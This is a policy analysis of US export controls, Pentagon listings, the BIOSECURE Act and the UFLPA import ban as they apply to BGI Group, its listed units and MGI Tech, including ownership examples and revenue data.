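In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS had decided that treating affiliates as separate made evasion too easy, because a listed company could set up a new firm and keep buying through it.

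The rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on November 10. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it to January 10, 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), published by the trade publication DIGITIMES, links the extension to the truce between the two governments. The suspension was still in force in early December 2026. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return when the suspension ends.

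Even then, the restrictions would extend only from a listed company to the companies it owns. They do not extend to a parent company unless this is stated in its subsidiary's listing, as the law firm Thompson Hine explains in *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). The four laboratories in this table are invented, but the last two companies are real.

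| Company | Ownership | Would the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | BGI Research owns 60% | Yes |
| Laboratory B | Laboratory A owns 50% | Yes, through Laboratory A |
| Laboratory C | BGI Research owns 30% and Forensic Genomics International 20% | Yes, because the shares add up to 50% |
| Laboratory D | BGI Research owns 49% and unlisted investors own the rest | No, but the stake is a red flag |
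| BGI Genomics | Parent of the listed Hong Kong unit | No, unless listed parties own half of it |
| MGI Tech | Wang Jian's holding companies own 52% | No |

Laboratory A is under the restrictions because BGI Research owns 60% of it, so Laboratory B, which Laboratory A half owns, comes under them too. BIS does not multiply the shares, so this applies even though BGI Research's indirect share of Laboratory B is only 30% (60% of 50%).

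The Affiliates Rule does not cover MGI Tech because Wang's stake leaves less than half of the company for the listed units to own. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* that the rule depends on ownership, not control, but that overlapping boards or other significant ties to a listed party are still a red flag. MGI Tech shares its chairman with BGI Group, which funds BGI Research, so a careful exporter would look more closely at where its goods are going.

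The rule would therefore change little for BGI unless the listed units own other companies. Sales to a subsidiary can still be risky while the rule is suspended. The *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* from Kharon, a compliance data company, notes that BIS still urges extra checks on shipments to a listed party's affiliates. The official text of the regulations may also confuse readers, because in 2026 it still included the suspended wording, with a note about the suspension at the end of the section.

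### Export limits and data collection

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the three units because of their work with genetic data, but the listing restricts only what others may send them. This is legally permissible because, as BIS has explained, the conduct behind a listing need not involve any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

BGI Research can still sequence samples from Chinese hospitals, and Forensic Genomics International can still build databases for Chinese police. Neither needs US permission to collect DNA in China or to analyze it on equipment not subject to the EAR. The listing also cannot stop them from giving the results to the police or the army, which was the risk BIS cited.

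The restrictions could slow this work if the units depended on US machines, chemicals or software they could not replace. BGI once relied heavily on American equipment. It bought more than 100 sequencers from Illumina in 2010, according to Wilson Sonsini. But by 2023 it could get sequencing machines from MGI Tech, which was not on the Entity List.

The listing does more to keep American DNA samples away from the units, since a US laboratory needs a license to ship them. That addresses a different worry from the surveillance of minorities in China, and it probably leaves a gap. The EAR covers information only if it counts as "technology", and a plain file of genome sequences is hard to describe as know-how for developing, making or using a product. So a US laboratory would need a license to mail a blood sample to BGI Research, but might not need one under the EAR if it sequenced the sample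 itself and emailed the file.

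## Effects on BGI and its partners, and later US measures

On March 21, 2023, the law firm Wilson Sonsini predicted that exports to China of samples, sequencer components and parts of sequencing kits would "likely dwindle". It also thought that companies developing rival sequencing technology might gain an advantage.

Both predictions are reasonable for trade with the three units, where most license applications face a presumption of denial. Total exports to China would be a poor test of the first, because they include shipments to many other buyers. Testing it requires a count of US shipments to the units before and after March 2023, and no such count appears to be public. Most of the available evidence comes from BGI companies' accounts and statements, and much of it concerns companies that are not on the Entity List.

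### The Hong Kong unit's business

BGI Genomics, which owns BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong), said that the unit had brought in "a relatively small percentage" of its revenue in 2022 and that the listing would have no material impact on its operations, according to Global Times' *BGI ‘disagrees with’ US’ restrictions* (2023). The company did not give the percentage.

BGI Genomics had total revenue of 7,046 million yuan in 2022, according to *新冠业务利润放缓，常规业务恢复稳健发展态势* (Du and Zhou, 2023), a broker's review of the company's annual report. About 710 million yuan of that came from the segment that serves researchers, which sells DNA synthesis and the analysis of DNA, proteins and other molecules. If the Hong Kong unit works only for researchers, it cannot have brought in more than about 10% of the total. The company's claim is therefore plausible, but a loss too small to matter to the parent could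 still be serious for the unit.

The research segment's revenue was growing again by 2026, reaching 337 million yuan in the first half of the year, 21% more than a year earlier, according to BGI Genomics' half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026). But the segment also includes work by units that are not on the Entity List, so its revenue could have grown even if the Hong Kong unit's American orders fell.

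In the same report, BGI Genomics warned investors that the 2020 listing of another subsidiary, Beijing Liuhe BGI, may limit that unit's purchases of items subject to the EAR. It said it had responded by adjusting overseas business with a high regulatory risk. This is the closest the report comes to acknowledging an effect, but it does not identify the business or put a value on it.

### Changes of supplier

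BGI Genomics reports that Chinese or in-house products have largely replaced the foreign enzymes, fluorescent probes and reagents it once used. It has also built a computing cluster with 192 Chinese Ascend processors, which it says helps it avoid the risks of foreign technology barriers. Changes like these would weaken the effect of an export restriction. However, the company presents the new sources of materials largely as protection against US tariffs, and mentions the Entity List as one of several risks to its supplies. It does not say how much of the change was due to the listing.

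BGI Research was already buying Chinese sequencing equipment before March 2023. At the end of 2022, BGI Group and other organizations controlled by Wang Jian owed MGI Tech 270 million yuan for sequencers, laboratory automation equipment and reagents, according to MGI Tech's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, which the China Securities Journal, 中国证券报 (2023), printed in May 2023. BGI Genomics owed 84.90% of this, and BGI Genomics and BGI Research together owed 95.44%, so BGI Research owed about 10.5%, or 28 million yuan.

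MGI Tech still relied on some foreign parts. Citing US-China relations, it had begun buying one to two years' supply of foreign materials in advance, and it held 66 million yuan worth of this reserve stock at the end of 2022. The listing did not restrict these imports.

### Universities and research partners

At least one American university, Georgetown, told its researchers about the restrictions. *The Office of Research Oversight’s U.S. Sanctions and Export Controls Update* named the three BGI units and mentioned the presumption of denial. The warning may have discouraged some researchers from sending samples, but it is not evidence that anyone stopped.

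No university or company appears to have announced ending a collaboration because of the listing. BGI Group (2026) said in June 2026 that it works with partners around the world, including in the United States. It did not name them, and they may not work with the three listed units.

It remains an open question whether BGI Research lost American co-authors after the listing, though its later publications could show this. BGI Genomics counts more than 631 papers by researchers who used its spatial technology, which maps gene activity across a slice of tissue. That is a cumulative total for users of one technology, so it cannot be compared with BGI Research's output before the listing. Even if joint papers continued at a steady rate, that would not disprove Wilson Sonsini's forecast, which was about physical shipments.

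### Why company totals cannot measure the effect

BGI Genomics' revenue fell by 47% between 2022 and 2025, which might look like the result of the listing.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,046 | +4.1% |
| 2023 | About 4,350 | −38% |
| 2024 | 3,867 | −11.1% |
| 2025 | 3,705 | −4.2% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,789 | +9.6% |

The 2024 figure comes from BGI Genomics' annual report, *2024年年度报告* (2025), and the 2025 figure from its *2025 Annual Board of Directors Work Report*. The 2023 figure follows from the 2024 revenue and the 11.1% decline the company reported for 2024.

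About four-fifths of the fall came in 2023, the year of the listing. But demand for Covid tests had collapsed in the last quarter of 2022, when China changed its Covid policy. Du and Zhou report that BGI Genomics' infection services brought in 2.30 billion yuan in 2022, nearly twice as much as in 2021, mainly because of Covid testing. The company also wrote off about 400 million yuan of Covid-related equipment and inventory.

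The Hong Kong unit was too small to explain most of the decline in BGI Genomics' annual revenue, which had fallen by 3.34 billion yuan by 2025. If the unit brought in at most 710 million yuan in 2022, losing all its customers would account for only about a fifth of that decline.

BGI Genomics attributed its 2024 loss of 903 million yuan to competition, lower prices, late payments by customers, write-downs, research spending and the cost of new buildings. The Entity List was not among the reasons it gave, though an effect on one small unit would hardly be a main cause of a loss that large. The company lost another 617 million yuan in 2025 and gave similar reasons, according to the news site Huanqiu's *华大基因2025年营收37亿 净利润亏损超6亿*.

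MGI Tech's sales are no better a measure of the listing's effect. Its revenue in the Americas fell by 31% in 2022, from 413 million to 284 million yuan, but this was before the listing, which did not cover MGI Tech. According to figures in 中国证券报, sales of laboratory automation equipment in the region fell by 203 million yuan, more than the total decline in revenue. MGI Tech identifies this equipment as its main Covid-related product. Its sequencer sales in the Americas more than tripled that year, to 61 million yuan.

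### The Pentagon list and the procurement law

Three other US measures affect dealings with BGI that the Entity List leaves open.

| Measure | BGI companies named | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, March 2023 | BGI Research, BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong), Forensic Genomics International | Sending them items subject to the EAR |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, updated June 2026 | BGI Group and seven affiliates; MGI Tech | Defense Department contracts |
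| BIOSECURE Act, December 2025 | None; an official list is due by December 18, 2026 | Federal purchases from listed companies, and use of their biotechnology in federally funded work |
| UFLPA Entity List, October 2026 | BGI Group, BGI Genomics, MGI Tech | Imports of their goods into the United States |

There is no evidence that the 2023 listing caused any of the other three. BGI Genomics says the Pentagon added it to the military list in October 2022, before the 2023 listing.

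The Pentagon updated its list on June 8, 2026, and Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update* (2026) names the BGI companies on it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Time to assess BIOSECURE risk*, they include Forensic Genomics International, so that unit is on both the Pentagon list and the Entity List.

Since June 30, 2026, the Defense Department has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies on its list, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains. From June 30, 2027, it will also have to avoid goods and services that include a listed company's products anywhere in the supply chain. That rule could affect a defense contractor that uses an MGI sequencer, even if it bought the machine from a dealer.

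According to BGI Group, the Pentagon accused it and its subsidiaries of being "a military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". BGI Group denied this and repeated that it is privately owned. The accusation is stronger than the 2023 finding, in which BIS cited only a risk that the units' work would reach military programs.

A listing can cause customers to leave before the law requires it. The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, to its list in June 2026. Customers and suppliers canceled contracts within weeks, and on August 7 a federal court temporarily blocked the designation. Greenberg Traurig reports that the Pentagon had misread its evidence, citing a "5.32% stake" held by a state-linked fund whose actual stake was closer to 0.001%. The ruling does not apply to BGI, and there is no similar public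 evidence of canceled contracts for the three BGI units.

Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act as part of the annual defense bill, and it became law on December 18, 2025. An earlier bill, introduced in 2024, had named BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics, but the final law names no company, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). It requires the White House Office of Management and Budget to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern".

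OMB can list a company that is on the Pentagon list if it finds that the company is involved in biotechnology equipment or services. It can also list any biotechnology company that it finds is controlled by or acts for a foreign adversary's government and poses a national security risk. Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern* treats every company on the Pentagon list, including BGI and MGI, as already covered. Ropes & Gray and Greenberg Traurig read the law as first requiring OMB's finding, which should be easy to make for a sequencing company.

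As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published its list, so BGI's inclusion is likely but not yet official. If agencies use all the time the law allows, the bans will begin around August 2028 for companies that OMB takes from the Pentagon list. An American laboratory could then no longer use a listed company's sequencers or services in work paid for by a federal grant.

The law lets agencies keep using existing contracts with some companies for five more years. Greenberg Traurig notes that this extension does not apply to companies already on the Pentagon list when the law passed, including BGI and MGI entities. Laboratories that depend on these entities' machines may therefore have to replace them sooner than equipment from companies the Pentagon added later.

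### The import ban of October 2026

On October 28, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security announced that it had added BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech to the UFLPA Entity List. Since October 29, US customs officers have had to presume that the companies' goods are barred from entry unless the importer proves that no forced labor was involved.

DHS found that all three companies work with the Xinjiang government to recruit, move or receive forced labor or members of persecuted groups, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). DHS also found that BGI Group and BGI Genomics met a second test, which covers companies that source material from Xinjiang or from government labor schemes.

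DHS's reason for the ban is similar to the one the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave in 2023. BIS wrote that the units' "collection and analysis of genetic data" risked contributing to surveillance. DHS said that collecting and analyzing genetic material "facilitate the monitoring, surveillance, and repression of ethnic minorities", according to ABC News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026).

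Whereas BIS had found only a risk, DHS found that the companies help the Xinjiang government build and run mass surveillance systems that use genetic data to monitor minorities. DHS cited "credible information, including corporate and government reporting" that the companies had supported genetic testing in Xinjiang. The reported reasons for the ban do not include BIS's second concern, diversion to the military.

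The link between genetic testing and forced labor is less clear. DHS described forced labor as part of the repression that genetic surveillance makes easier. That could be true, but the first legal test describes recruiting or moving workers, which is different from helping with surveillance. Neither ABC News nor Newsroom America reports a specific labor transfer the companies took part in or a specific material they bought.

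The two outlets also differ on who controls MGI Tech. According to ABC News, DHS said that BGI Group has a controlling stake in the company. Newsroom America's version is that MGI Tech and BGI Group have the same ultimate controlling shareholder, which fits better with Wang Jian's 52% stake.

All three companies rejected the allegations in statements to the Global Times, as Ma (2026) reports in *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting; ‘forced labor’ allegations absurd*. BGI Group said that it "has not engaged in any form of forced labor", but the statement Ma quotes does not specifically address genetic surveillance. MGI Tech said that it would challenge its designation and seek removal, and that the US accounted for a limited part of its business. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, objected that the US government had stretched the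 forced labor accusation to cover even plant and animal genetic material.

China's Ministry of Commerce said forced labor does not exist in China and accused the United States of using human rights as a pretext for protectionism. The ministry also said the ban goes against the consensus between the two countries' leaders and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms* (2026).

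### The current status of the three listings

The 2023 listings appear to remain in force. In August 2026, BGI Genomics still treated its Hong Kong unit's listing as a business risk. The company said in March 2023 that it was asking BIS for the specific reasons for the listing, and it now says it stays in contact with the relevant US departments. It does not say whether BIS ever explained the decision.

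No removal request, lawsuit or amendment concerning the three entries is publicly known, though BGI could have asked the End-User Review Committee for removal without announcing it. MGI Tech's planned challenge to the import ban would not remove a BGI unit from the Commerce Department's Entity List, nor would WuXi AppTec's court victory concerning the Pentagon list.
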